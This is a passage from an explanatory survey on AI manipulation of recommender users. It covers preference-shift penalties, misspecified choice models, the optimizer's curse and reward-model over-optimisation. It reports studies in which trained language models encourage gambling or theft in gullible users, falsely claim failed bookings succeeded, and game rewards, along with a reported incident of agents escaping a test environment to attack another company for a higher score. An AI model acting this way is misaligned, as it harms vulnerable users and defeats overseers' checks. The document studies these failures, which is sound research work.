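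The error leads to poor service, because the real person, at 0.3, gets a feed chosen for someone at 0.8. The objective can't reveal the problem, because it is also calculated from the predicted clicks of the imaginary person, who would like the feed. Real clicks would reveal it, so there is good reason to keep recording them even though they can't safely serve as the reward.

The feed may also change the real person as a side effect. Under the mere-exposure rule with a speed of 0.1, seven items at 0.8 would move someone from 0.3 to 0.56, more than halfway to the mistaken estimate. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world stable if actions not aimed at it rarely harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, since people already meet influences from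 many directions. But they also describe a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalising. Removing the incentive would not protect that user, and they doubt anyone can prove stability in general.

The protection also fails if the system can affect the estimate. Carroll and colleagues' network infers a user's initial preferences from later choices, which the system has influenced. This does no harm on average if the model is correct, because nothing the system shows can then shift the estimate's expected value. But when the model is wrong, the system can shift that value, and it may gain by prompting choices that make the user's initial preferences look easier to satisfy. An estimate made entirely from earlier data avoids this.

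### The 2022 metric under a wrong forecast

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 penalty compares how engaging a chosen item is under two sets of preferences. They call it a distance, but this comparison makes it more like a counterfactual objective, although the resemblance is only partial.

Suppose a user's taste would naturally settle at 30 degrees on the circle of tastes, but the model predicts 80 degrees. A 50-degree mismatch between taste and item lowers engagement from 1 to cos 50°, or 0.64. The last column combines the two engagement figures, weighting actual taste by one third and the predicted safe taste by two thirds.

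| What the system does | Engagement by actual taste | Engagement by predicted safe taste | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taste at 30° and serves an item at 30° | 1 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Leaves the taste at 30° and serves an item at 80° | 0.64 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Moves the taste to 80° and serves an item at 80° | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the score consisted only of engagement by the predicted safe taste, the system could get the maximum without moving the user's taste. It would serve the wrong items but have no incentive to manipulate the user. But Carroll and colleagues left a third of the weight on actual preferences, so the system scores highest by moving the user to the mistaken forecast. With a correct forecast of 30 degrees, it would score 1 by leaving the user alone and serving an item at 30 degrees, and 0.76 by moving them.

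The table also assumes that the system can get someone to take an item at 80 degrees without changing their taste. But in the simulation, users pick from a mixed list. Each of the six lists available to the recommender spreads widely around its centre, with a standard deviation of 60 degrees, so changing a user's taste makes them more likely to pick the items that the mistaken forecast favours.

The errors in Carroll and colleagues' learned model did surprisingly little damage. The model estimated the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's engagement under natural-drift preferences at 2.05 instead of −1.09, but still ranked that recommender below the penalised one. A designer comparing the two would therefore have chosen correctly, but approving any recommender with an estimate above zero would have let the manipulative, unpenalised one through.

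They also trained a penalised recommender entirely on users simulated by the learned model, then tested it on the true dynamics. Its three engagement measures summed to 15.52, compared with 16.05 for a recommender trained on the true dynamics. Using the imperfect model therefore lowered the total by about 3%, though the training data suited the test unusually well.

### Three baselines in one simulation

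In Farquhar and colleagues' recommender experiment, all three baselines slowed the drift in tastes about equally, which gives some idea of how accurate an imputed baseline has to be. They took the simulation from earlier work by Krueger and colleagues. At each step it draws ten users, choosing loyal types more often, and a small neural network recommends a topic to each. Users click with a probability that matches their interest in the topic. A click earns a reward of 1 and makes that type of user more loyal. Interest in a topic grows when users see it, whether or not they click, at a rate of 0.003, compared with 0.03 for loyalty.

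The networks learn by gradient descent, and every ten steps copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. Over 2,000 steps, this selection favours networks whose users have become loyal and predictable. Farquhar and colleagues recalculated the score used for selection as if users had the tastes given by one of the baselines: a simulated random policy, a hand-written drift rule or the users' initial tastes.

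Over 100 runs, loyalty changed as fast as it did without the safeguard, as intended. The calculation added less than 15% to training time.

The three baselines gave similar results, which fits the theory that removing the incentive depends more on keeping the baseline independent of the system's actions than on estimating it accurately. But the experiment was an easy test. Interests changed slowly, so the initial tastes were probably fairly close to the tastes under random recommendations. None of the baselines was a deliberately bad estimate, such as the tastes of a different user. The baselines were also used only in the selection score. Between selections, the networks kept adapting to their users by gradient descent, which limited how much a wrong baseline could harm the recommendations.

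An accurate recommender also caused more drift than a random one simply because it kept showing people topics they already liked. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy moves recommenders between groups of users so that they benefit less from changes they have caused. In this simulation, it slowed the drift at first, but it also made the recommendations more accurate in the long run, and tastes ended up drifting further. A perfect baseline would not have prevented this kind of drift, because the recommender causes it without benefiting from it.

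### Present preferences, misread or already changed

A current-preference objective can use an accurate estimate of someone's preferences that still reflects earlier influence. For example, the system may first meet Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues (2024) add that if Bob later returned to his natural state by chance, the system's best action under this objective would be to convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because a converted Bob asks for more conspiracy theories.

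Another of their examples involves no earlier manipulation. A therapy chatbot learns what a user called Charlie initially wants and then maximises it over many conversations. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would soon have started questioning them on his own.

The estimate may also be wrong because the person is still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who sees only such a person's choices, for instance those of a film viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that the viewer's average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then do nearly as well as the viewer by assuming that the latest choice is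 the best one. But no method is guaranteed to recover the full set of preferences, and in the worst case the total error grows in proportion to the number of choices. Two viewers who both settle on thrillers may rank comedies and documentaries in opposite ways. Knowing only the favourite genre is enough to recommend thrillers, but not to calculate a penalty that compares how two sets of preferences value the same documentary.

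However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the relative values of all the options in the long run if the viewer follows a logit choice model with a known decisiveness and their estimates of their own tastes converge on the truth. The observer does this by choosing the values that match how often the viewer has picked each option. In the short run, the viewer's early experiments still affect the estimate. Someone who picks thrillers for 25% of their first 20 films and 80% of the next 20 has picked them 52.5% of the time overall, so a system that froze its estimate at that point would treat a clear favourite as a moderate one.

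### Errors that permit manipulation and errors that block learning

Every family of objectives can fail in two directions. Some errors reward the system for changing a person or fail to penalize its influence. Others lead it to resist or ignore changes that the person would have made for good reasons.

| Objective | Errors that permit manipulation | Errors that block learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty | Overestimating natural drift, or underestimating the response to the system | Underestimating natural drift, or overestimating the response to the system |
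| Counterfactual | Using an estimate that the system's actions can shift | Using a baseline that leaves out what the person would have learned |
| Current-preference | Learning preferences after earlier influence | Learning preferences while the person is still exploring |

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes block learning. They expect any list of safe shifts to be incomplete, so their penalty will count against some harmless policies. That may be reasonable for a video feed, but it would do much more harm in a tutor or therapist, whose purpose is to help people change. Even an accurate baseline can be restrictive here because, as the 2024 paper notes, an objective based on natural drift misses improvements that would happen only with the system's help.

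Errors that block learning are also easier to overlook. Tests for manipulation usually look for unexpected change, but a person kept from learning changes less than expected. To catch such an error, a designer would have to check whether similar people who never used the system learned more.

### How far a small error in the choice model can spread

All of these objectives use a choice model to infer preferences from behaviour, and no choice model of real people will be perfect. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) frames the practical question as how much of the error a designer has to remove. If small errors in the choice model caused only small errors in the inferred preferences, gradual improvement would be enough.

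Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a nearly correct model of how people choose does not, in general, guarantee nearly correct inferred preferences. They consider tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed choice model and any set of recorded actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, in every situation and under every reward function. The recorded actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, yet the squared error in the inferred preferences is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the actions that happen to be in the data, so Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice.

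They also prove a more hopeful result. Let $\theta^*$ be the person's true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Under an extra condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times(\text{average mismatch between the person and the model})$$

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The condition is strong log-concavity, and $c$ measures its strength. Roughly, it means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where this fails, though it seems natural for someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla.

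Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be loose. For someone who is more short-sighted than the model assumes, Hong and colleagues bound the mismatch in terms of the discount factor. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.8 and an assumed one of 0.9, the bound is 50. A mismatch that large would mean that the model assigned almost zero probability to the person's ordinary behaviour, so the bound rules out very little.

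Their experiments were more encouraging than their bounds. In three small grid worlds and a moon-landing game, the inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model approached the simulated person's true behaviour. The result was similar for simulated players who were still learning the game. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad, and trained a model to imitate them. As they moved the assumed choice model step by step from near-perfect play to the imitation, the error in the inferred reward fell without sudden jumps. But each task had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, whereas a person's tastes involve many.

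Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about the choice models that researchers use most. They measure error on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. If the assumed discount factor or transition function (which gives the consequences of each action) is even slightly wrong, using these models doesn't guarantee an error below 0.5.

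Suppose, for example, that someone can pay 900 now to receive 1,000 at the next step. If their discount factor is 0.9, the offer is worth nothing to them, so they accept it half the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 values the offer at 10, and concludes from the person accepting only half the time that they dislike something else about it by 10. If the amounts were 90,000 and 100,000, an error of only 0.0001 in the discount factor would have the same effect. Published estimates of discount factors vary widely, so real errors are likely to be much larger than that.

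People who plan ahead choose what to click partly based on how the feed will respond and how their own tastes will change. A small error in the preference-dynamics model can then distort the inferred preferences whose changes the model is supposed to describe. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 choice model avoids this problem by assuming that people choose only for the moment. If that assumption is false, the model is wrong about how people choose. *Human irrationality* found that assuming the wrong type of irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In its example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away, and an observer who assumes foresight with random mistakes concludes that the person values the two about equally.

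An error about how decisively people choose is harmless by Skalse and Abate's measure because it only rescales the rewards, but a penalty on preference shifts depends on that scale. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that an error about which options people had can be catastrophic. Such errors can arise in recommendation systems because their logs often don't record everything a person saw.

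The two groups disagree partly about how to measure error. Hong and colleagues use the distance between parameters, which places a faint liking close to a faint dislike. Skalse and Abate object that the two lead to opposite decisions. Their own measure ignores how strongly a person cares, so it treats a mistake about someone who is almost indifferent as serious, although the mistake may do that person little harm. Their proofs also concern what can go wrong in the worst case, and give little indication of how often it does. But typical accuracy may be a poor guide for a system that optimises against the inferred preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that optimisation leads to particular regions, and the model has to be reliable there.

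Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results. This would help explain why Hong and colleagues' experiments, each of which had only one unknown number, went well. A designer who has independent evidence that a user's tastes vary in only a few ways is therefore in a better position than one who allows for any preferences. But if the designer's restrictions exclude the user's real preferences, more data will not correct the mistake.

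## How an optimising agent exploits errors in the model

A model that is accurate about most policies can still lead an optimising system to choose the wrong one. The system compares many policies and keeps the one the model scores highest. A policy can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates it, so the chosen policy is more likely than the others to be overestimated.

### Picking the highest of many estimates

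Suppose a designer has 1,000 equally good policies, and a model scores each one with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The scores are right on average, but the policy with the top score is the one with the largest positive error, which averages about 3.2 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the top score will be about 6.5 points too high on average.

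Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The expected disappointment grows slowly with the number of options. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives values of 0.85 standard deviations for three options, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. For a million, the figure is about 4.9. These figures assume that the errors are independent. A thousand small variants of one feed would share most of their errors, so the one chosen would be overrated by much less.

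Real policies also differ in quality, so the winner deserves part of its score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_n$ the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. On average, the winner is overrated by

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_n$$

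and is truly better than the average policy by $h^2\sigma\kappa_n$. If real differences vary as much as errors do, the best-scoring of 1,000 policies is really better by about 2.3 standard deviations of the error, and looks better by twice that. The search was worth doing, but half of the apparent gain is false.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that checking a model against a second one trained on separate data often fails in practice. The check solves the problem of random errors, because the two models' random errors are independent, but it doesn't remove bias. A misspecified model has the same bias however much data it gets. A regularised model, which training keeps close to simple predictions, tends to predict effects near zero where data are scarce. A second model of the same type will usually share these biases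 and confirm the first one's mistake.

A simulation in which an algorithm assigns refugees to cities illustrates this problem. It was designed so that no assignment could beat a random one, yet the standard evaluation method produced estimated employment gains of about 60%. Published studies that used this method on real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't prove that those gains were false, and one of the research teams has since established gains with a method that relies on observed outcomes instead of a model's predictions. No such check exists for a shift penalty, because nobody observes the no-influence baseline.

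### What a shift penalty selects for

Suppose a system gains 1 point of engagement for each unit it shifts someone's preferences and loses 2 points for each unit of shift that the model detects. If the model detects every shift, any shift lowers the system's total score, so the system leaves preferences alone.

Now suppose the model detects 95% of the shift from most kinds of influence, but only 40% of the shift from one kind, such as videos that work by making the viewer feel lonely. The well-detected kinds incur a penalty of 1.9 per unit, which still exceeds the gain of 1. The poorly detected kind incurs a penalty of 0.8, for a net gain of 0.2 per unit, so the system does best to use as much of it as possible. If such videos are rare in the platform's records, a test on those records would show that the model detects nearly all influence, but the winning policy relies on the kind it mostly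 misses. Raising the penalty to 3 per unit of detected shift would deter this policy, but the system would still gain from any kind of influence for which the model detects less than a third of the shift. In the same way, optimisation can favour influencing users whose susceptibility the model underestimates.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) argues that average accuracy is the wrong target for a simulator. A model that is 99% accurate can be wrong about one crucial transition, and a policy can learn to visit that transition repeatedly. The paper also proves that finding the policy with the largest error in its simulated value can be turned into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's error at each step as the reward. The methods used to train a recommender are therefore well suited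 to finding a model's flaws, even when that isn't the goal.

Their remedy is to treat the training of a simulator as a game between an estimator and an optimiser. Write $V_\pi(M)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in the real world and $V_\pi(\hat M)$ for its value in the simulator. The estimator chooses $\hat M$ and the optimiser chooses $\pi$:

$$\min_{\hat M}\max_{\pi}\;\bigl|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\bigr|$$

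In simulated control tasks, this reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most. The game requires data on what happens under the policies that the optimiser finds. An engineer can collect this data by running a robot, but for a shift penalty, the baseline would again be missing.

### Unfamiliar feeds and missing parts of the person

A system can get an undeserved score by planning into situations that the data never covered. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation, the recommender chose from six lists at each of ten steps, which allows about 60 million sequences, but the training data contained only 7,500 histories. If a model tends to predict no effect where data are scarce, the most unusual feeds will look the safest. More varied data would reduce this problem, but a platform may have good reasons not to try those feeds on real people.

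A system can also influence a person by changing something about them that the model leaves out. For example, a user's taste in videos might stay the same while they come to believe that every other news source lies, and so they visit the platform more often. Engagement rises, but a penalty that compares only tastes stays at zero. More data of the same kind would not help, because the penalty has no term for that belief.

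Dann and colleagues recommend leaving out of a model anything that has no effect on the value of any policy. For example, a simulator of a room with a television showing static does not need to predict the static. This is sensible when the score covers everything the designer cares about. If the score is engagement, the same advice would let a model omit any change in a person that does not affect what they click.

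### Teaching the model something convenient

A system can exploit errors in a third way if it keeps learning about people while it acts, because its actions then affect the evidence it learns from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives two conditions for a learning process that is safe from this. Its running example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor, and who decides by asking one parent and accepting the answer. Success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. The child represents the agent, and the parent's answer determines the agent's reward function.

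Let $h$ be everything the agent has done and observed, $\mu$ a possible world, and $R$ a reward function. A learning process is uninfluenceable if

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The right reward function then depends only on which world the agent is in, and the agent's actions affect only how much it learns about which world that is. For example, if the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals the same fact.

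The weaker condition is that the process is unriggable, which means that the agent's choice of policy doesn't change the reward function it expects to end up with on average. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. The choice of parent can then change the answer, but the child can't predict how. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

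An agent with a riggable process will even give up reward to get the answer it prefers. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads an agent to choose an action that is certain to lose reward according to every reward function it might learn. But an agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example, an agent is normally rewarded for winning at chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for losing instead. The process is unriggable because the chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way. The agent still switches, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

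A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent use what it would have learned under a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from it about what the envelope would have contained.

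The experiments tested the idea with simple agents on a grid of twelve squares, where each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer defined the true reward.

| What the parents would say | Type of learning process | Standard agent's own score | Standard agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
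| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but on either career | Uninfluenceable | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, asking either parent would settle on the less rewarding career. Until the agent asks, the learning process gives each career a probability of one half, so the agent pursues the banker's money without asking and counts half its value. A recommender would act similarly if it never offered a user a kind of documentary they would love, because the platform has few of them and its current estimate of the user's tastes is easier to satisfy. Retraining the platform's preference model on the resulting records would not improve its estimate of the user's taste for those documentaries.

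Both conditions depend on the agent's prior beliefs, so if its choice model is wrong, a system may still be able to steer a process that is formally uninfluenceable. The counterfactual version, like the counterfactual objectives, needs a model of preference dynamics. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, whereas platforms change their models constantly.

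### Exploitation and unfamiliarity in one simulation

The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues is a rare case where exploitation can be measured, because recommenders were trained both inside the learned model and on the true simulated users, then each was scored under both the model and the true dynamics. Each total below is the sum of engagement under users' actual preferences, their initial preferences and their preferences under random recommendations. The last three columns show how much the model overestimated each part, with a minus sign where it underestimated it.

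| Long-horizon recommender | Model's total | True total | Error, actual preferences | Error, initial preferences | Error, preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained in the model | 7.17 | 3.36 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 3.31 |
| No penalty, trained on true users | 8.91 | 6.33 | −1.91 | 1.36 | 3.14 |
| Penalty, trained in the model | 15.15 | 15.52 | 0.30 | −0.67 | −0.02 |
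| Penalty, trained on true users | 14.87 | 16.05 | 0.14 | −0.64 | −0.69 |

Exploitation cannot explain the whole gap in the first row, where the model's estimate was more than twice the recommender's true total. The model also overestimated the total for the unpenalised recommender trained on true users, by 2.58, even though that recommender was not trained on the model. A large part of the gap must therefore come from the model's inaccuracy in unfamiliar situations, in this case with users under heavy manipulation.

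The errors in the individual columns support this reading. The unpenalised recommenders were trained only to raise engagement under users' actual preferences, and on that measure the model overrated the recommender trained inside it by just 0.09. Nearly all of the overestimate for that recommender is in the last column, which its training did not reward, and there the model overrated both unpenalised recommenders by about the same amount.

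Comparing the two unpenalised recommenders shows the effect of training inside the model more clearly. The model underestimated the engagement of the recommender trained on true users by 1.91, but did not underestimate that of the recommender trained inside the model. This difference is to be expected, because training inside a model selects strategies to which the model gives high estimates and misses those it underestimates. As a result, the recommender trained inside the model achieved true engagement of 6.40, compared with 7.49 for the one trained on true users.

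The penalised recommenders were trained on all three measures, so exploitation of the penalty should show up in their totals. The model underestimated both totals, but by only 0.37 for the recommender trained inside it, compared with 1.18 for the other. As a result, the model ranked the recommender trained inside it higher, although that recommender was really worse by 0.53. Training inside the model may therefore have produced a relative advantage of about 0.8, which the model's general tendency to underrate penalised recommenders concealed.

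The simulation shows that a large gap between a model's score and the truth does not by itself prove exploitation. It can't show how large either effect would be on a real platform. The standard errors were below 0.1, but they measure only variation between simulated histories, so a second round of training might have given different results. With only six lists, the recommender had little room to search for flaws. The simulated users had no beliefs about the world for it to change, and it could not affect the data that trained the model.

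### Over-optimised reward models

There is much more evidence about reward models, which predict how people would rate a language model's answers. In 2023, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained smaller proxies to imitate it. As they optimised answers against a proxy, the stand-in's score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that in that work the problem was less severe with larger proxies, and that the size of the language model being optimised made little difference, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across many training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the last.

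Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data to the picture. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Let $K$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, which measures how far optimisation has moved it. They prove that the true improvement can grow at most roughly as

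$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Optimising harder than the data support therefore brings no further benefit and may do harm. With a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the formula closely fitted the best achievable scores, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. If the limit is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

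Aouad and colleagues compare reward optimisation to choosing among independent normal variables with noisy information, which links their law to the example of the 1,000 policies. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives $K\approx5.9$, so their bound on the true improvement is $\sqrt{2K}\approx3.4$ standard deviations of answer quality, close to the exact figure of 3.2. The share of the improvement that is real would range from none, with a judge that scored at random, to all of it, with a perfect judge.

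*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses optimisation to find errors in preference models. In its game, the two players are language models, and the five preference models stay fixed. The first player writes an answer on which the preference models should agree, and the second writes an alternative that should make them disagree. Disagreement was a useful sign of error. The five models' average judgement was wrong for 40.6% of the comparisons in the tenth with the most disagreement, compared with 24.3% overall. After training, 9.6% of the players' comparisons were both high in disagreement and wrongly judged, up from 4.4%.

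This search for errors is incomplete, because just over half of the errors in the trained players' comparisons fell below the disagreement threshold. The players' overall error rate also fell, from 34.3% before training to 19.4% after it. Another language model acted as the human judge, and Formenti and colleagues have not yet shown that correcting the errors makes the preference models more robust. Some methods use this kind of disagreement to make a system more cautious, but they can't detect an error that all the models share.

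*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports the result closest to the case of a simulated recommender user. It trained an agent to carry out tasks for a user played by a language model. When the simulated user's replies hardly varied, the agent kept earning high rewards in training while its real performance got worse. Its performance held up when the simulated user was more varied. Language models tend to produce simulated users who are too alike, so a recommender trained on such users could learn to satisfy their peculiarities.

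Tests before training may give little warning that a model will exploit its reward. *SimHack* (2026) found that the initial rate of exploitation doesn't reliably predict when a model will start exploiting its reward, because the details of training also matter. None of these experiments measured changes in real people's preferences, but they show how often optimisation exposes the errors of a learned judge.

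### Whether exploitation requires an intention to deceive

Choosing the policy with the highest of 1,000 scores reliably picks an overrated one, and it requires no intention. Aouad and colleagues found the same scaling law when they picked the best-scoring of many answers as when they used an idealised form of reinforcement learning. Armstrong and colleagues' agents learned a value for each move in each of 36 states. One agent, which could not represent deception, avoided asking its parents because the moves that led to an answer had lower values.

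More capable systems can also find high-scoring strategies without being able to recognise them. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), researchers trained a language model to write plans that a simulator scored. They then showed it 441 pairs of plans, each with one that had scored well and one that had not, and it could not reliably tell which was which. They take this as evidence that the model had not just found tricks that worked on the simulator. But training could have favoured such tricks without giving the model any knowledge of them that it could report. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the model deliberately deceiving the simulator than against it exploiting the simulator's errors.

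Some systems seem to pursue a score more deliberately. Formenti and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment during an evaluation and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get a higher score. An agent that can reason about how it is scored could look for new errors after training has ended, and could behave differently when it detects a test. A recommender without that ability can exploit only the errors that its training happened to reward. But it may manipulate its users just as much, and a search for deceptive plans inside it would find none.

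## Average models and people who are unusually easy to influence

Optimisation may exploit a model's errors about only a few people. A preference-dynamics model can correctly predict the average response to a feed and still be badly wrong about the users who are easiest to influence.

### What an average hides

Suppose one policy shifts the preferences of 2% of users by 5 units and leaves everyone else's unchanged, while another shifts every user's preferences by 0.1. The mean shift is 0.1 in both cases, so a penalty on the square of the mean is 0.01 for both. A penalty on the mean of the squares is $0.02\times5^2=0.5$ for the first policy and 0.01 for the second.

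Opposite shifts can also cancel out in an average. If a feed pushes 2% of users 5 units to the left and another 2% 5 units to the right, and leaves everyone else unchanged, the mean shift is zero but the mean squared shift is 1.

The penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 uses an estimate for each user, but it adds up differences in engagement without squaring them. A large loss for one user therefore counts the same as small losses for many users that add up to the same amount.

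A randomised trial can give a hint that an effect is uneven. If people's survey answers have a variance of 1 without the feed, the first policy raises it to about 1.49, provided the people it moves started with the same spread of answers as everyone else. The second policy doesn't change the variance. But if the people who move started at one extreme, the variance could fall. The trial doesn't identify the people who moved in either case.

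### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can make a language model single out people who are unusually easy to influence. They built four settings with about 128,000 opening situations in total.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
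|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, which the user can't see | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something risky | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | A user reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

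The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In most settings, another copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. They used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with the new model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

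At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. That is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. These users' profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

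The profile made targeting easy, so the researchers tried removing it. In one version, gameable and other users started with identical descriptions, and the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. In another version, the descriptions differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned that users who liked red were gameable.

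In these follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable, and that share strongly affects how informative a cue must be. Suppose a harmful reply gains 3 rating points with a gameable user and loses 5 with anyone else. It raises the expected rating only if the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 5/8. When half the users are gameable, a cue that is 1.7 times as common among them as among the others is enough. When 2% are, the cue has to be 82 times as common. A profile that describes someone as gullible may be that informative, but a couple of messages often won't be. The experiments therefore show that a model can target a small minority with a clear cue and can find subtle cues in a large group, but not that it can target a small minority using subtle cues.

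The therapy setting also did not simulate any change in preferences. Each conversation consisted of a single reply, which the user rated immediately, and the gameable users already wanted encouragement. A penalty on preference shifts would therefore never have applied, and an objective based on the users' present preferences might have rated the replies highly. The action-advice setting comes closer to simulating influence, because the model's reply affected what the user did next and how they felt about it later.

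Williams and colleagues tested two main remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the data. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but the trained model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, it stopped lying and instead steered users away from making bookings, which is harder to notice.

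Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Safety training improved the benchmark scores of models that were still harmful in therapy conversations. Benchmarks average over many ordinary prompts, so they have the same weakness as a penalty on the mean.

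### What newer models and real users have added

The experiments used models that are now very old, and the researchers say some of the situations were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and harmful choices led to good experiences. *PRISM-X* (2026) gives another reason for caution about simulated users. Its simulated users flattered the model heavily from their first reply, whereas real people became only slightly more flattering over a conversation. Real users and models also encouraged each other's attempts to build a relationship, but simulated users kept trying at the same high rate however the model responded, and the model gradually withdrew. A model trained on such users could learn cues that don't exist in real conversations.

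OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* provides evidence for the general incentive. It explains that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The account concerns the model's behaviour in general, so it is not evidence that the update targeted particular people.

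*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined over 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs were also rated above average, while those in which users had acted against their own values were rated below average, often because the users regretted what they had done. The ratings can't show whether the same users would have preferred a better answer, because they were never shown one.

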